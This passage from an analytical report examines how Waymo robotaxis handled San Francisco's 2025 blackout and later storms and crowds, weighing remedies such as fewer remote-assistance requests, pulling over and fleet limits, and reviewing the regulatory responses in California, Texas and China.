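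San Francisco's power failure knocked out several shared resources at once: traffic lights, electricity at some of Waymo's facilities and, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), mobile phone networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, not to lost connections. An earthquake could cause both, and damaged roads could leave fewer ways around the stopped cars.

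### What could keep the roads clear

One remedy is to let cars cross junctions without requesting confirmation when the traffic lights are out. In the example with 900 cars, halving the requests from 30 to 15 a minute prevents a backlog. Waymo chose this approach when it updated its cars to cross "more decisively" during power cuts.

Having a person confirm that a car can cross may still prevent injuries, because drivers on the other road may not stop at a dark signal, and a police officer may be directing traffic by hand. Suppose that confirmation prevents one injury in every 50,000 crossings. Without it, 7,000 crossings would cause 0.14 extra injuries on average, or about one in every seven blackouts like San Francisco's. That risk might be worth taking to avoid delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes. If confirmation instead prevents one injury in every 1,000 crossings, removing it would cause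 an average of seven injuries in one evening, and waiting would be much safer. These rates are invented, but a company could estimate the real ones by checking how often its remote staff correct a car that was about to cross.

Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. The cars were asking for help when uncertain, so the figure does not show how safe they would be if they asked less often. On 17 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Nothing links the order to the changes for dark signals, but construction zones also force a car to choose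 between driving on and waiting.

Reserve staff would allow the cars to remain cautious. Waymo told the March hearing that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. This can be enough on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once. To prepare for a blackout, a company has to pay people who are idle most of the time or train other employees to take over quickly. Reserve staff also can't help if the mobile network fails. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance.

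Cars could also move aside before they stop. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that sends its request 100 metres before the junction gives the staff ten seconds to answer. If no answer comes, it can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by pulling over while it still has room. The staff can then take as long as they need, and the ambulance can get past. This seems the most useful remedy because it works whether the delay comes from a queue or a broken connection. But the car must still be able to drive, and there must be free space at the kerb, which many cars may need at once.

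Withdrawing the fleet removes the problem if the withdrawal doesn't block the streets. If 800 cars set off together for depots that can admit 10 a minute, the last will get in after 80 minutes, and hundreds may queue outside. In December, Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. Starting early matters because cars become harder to move as traffic builds, and an electric car that waits for hours can run out of power.

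Regulators could also limit the number of cars. If each car requests help once every 30 minutes of driving and staff can clear 20 requests a minute, a fleet of up to 600 avoids a lasting backlog. If the cars need help half as often, the limit rises to 1,200. In Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), an Uber and Lyft driver, who competes with robotaxis for work, proposed restricting self-driving cars to 5% of California's rideshare vehicles. That cap would apply equally to a company that could clear its cars in minutes and one that could not. San Francisco has made a more useful proposal, which is that companies prepare emergency plans that become more demanding as their fleets grow and test those plans in exercises with the city.

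Companies could have foreseen this kind of failure, so it is important to test before an emergency. In October 2025, two months before the blackout, a paper cited by Smart Cities Dive argued that officials should not wait for an emergency to find out whether robotaxi companies can meet their obligations.

### What had improved by July and November 2026

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for a fireworks display. Afterwards, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and needed towing, and one carrying passengers drove over a lit firework. Nobody was hurt, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

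The trigger was different from December's, so the event is weak evidence about whether the cars had become better at crossing dark junctions. It is stronger evidence about Waymo's planning, because the company knew the date of the fireworks in advance but still left dozens of cars where they could get stuck. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie told California's transportation secretary that, according to reports, the controls emergency workers use to take over a car "did not work as designed". If the reports are right, a problem that had taken up firefighters' time in December still existed.

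Waymo was only one cause of the jam. Barmann (2026) explains in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that more people had come than expected, many in their own cars. Uber sent a letter blaming Waymo for several obstructions, but Uber competes with Waymo for passengers. Waymo responded that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events.

In November, the company acted earlier. It tracked a storm due on 18 November and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. It paused the service at about 11 am, when streets had flooded, but at least two cars still got stuck. One stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole on Oak Street and blocked one of the few lanes that drivers could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*).

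Stopping in front of deep water is sensible, since a car that drives in may be damaged or trap its passengers. But the Oak Street car, like those in December, stopped where other traffic needed to pass. With more storms forecast, Waymo paused its service again from 4 am on 23 November, this time before the storms arrived. The pause had no end date, according to Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*.

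| Date | Trigger | When Waymo withdrew cars | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2025 | Power failure | Suspended service about an hour after requests surged | 1,593 long stops, from various causes |
| 4 July 2026 | Crowds and heavy traffic | Too late to prevent dozens from getting stuck | Dozens stranded, some without power |
| 18 November 2026 | Flooding | Reduced the fleet before the storm, then paused service | At least two cars stuck |
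| 23 November 2026 | Storm forecast | Paused service before the storm | No cars carrying passengers during the pause |

Waymo therefore seems to have become better at withdrawing its cars, although the four events are too different for an exact comparison. There is less evidence that the cars cope better in an emergency. Withdrawing them beforehand avoids testing this and leaves people without transport. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, told ABC7 that keeping driverless cars away from major events could work for a short time but was not a permanent solution, because a hospital worker still has to get to an emergency room. Waymo also can't withdraw its cars ahead of an event that nobody can forecast, such as an earthquake.

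### How regulators responded

California adopted its new rules for driverless cars four months after the blackout. The rules let local emergency officials close an area to these cars by electronic order. The company must tell its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the order, according to the California DMV. It must also give emergency workers a way to override a car manually, and report when its cars are immobilised. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, without suspending the whole service.

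The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, three days before the Presidio jam, according to Digital Policy Alert. The two-minute deadline does not help when a car is stuck in traffic, because the car cannot leave however quickly the company tells it to, so officials would have to close the area before the roads fill up. At the March hearing, the city's emergency and fire departments asked Waymo to connect their existing "avoid the area" messages directly to its software. The company would not commit to this, but the new rules require it to act on such orders.

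The CPUC is also considering rules. In January, Waymo told the commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues that these rules needed to address. San Francisco disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans and for data on where stops happen and how long they last. Waymo had at first claimed that even the total number of stops was confidential, but then released it voluntarily. The total is of limited use for planning because ten stops outside a fire station may matter more than a hundred on quiet streets. Separately, CPUC staff asked Waymo for its procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions, and Waymo supplied them in May, according to a CPUC letter on a Waymo application (CPUC, 2026).

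A Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026, according to KQED. Texas Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to obtain state authorisation before they operate driverless cars, and to explain to emergency services how to deal with them. The state can withdraw the authorisation if the cars endanger the public. The explanation helps a crew that reaches a stopped car, but moving the car still takes time, and the delay could harm the patient.

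*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China suspended authorisations for robotaxis for several months after the Wuhan stoppage and had resumed them by late July. China is also preparing a mandatory national standard. According to the first ifeng article, the draft completed in June requires a car to respond reasonably on its own when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. This would directly address the San Francisco backlog, and the Wuhan stoppage too if a lost connection turns out to be the cause. The standard's effect depends largely on what the authorities accept as reasonable, because if stopping in the lane is enough, 100 cars could comply and still block an elevated road.
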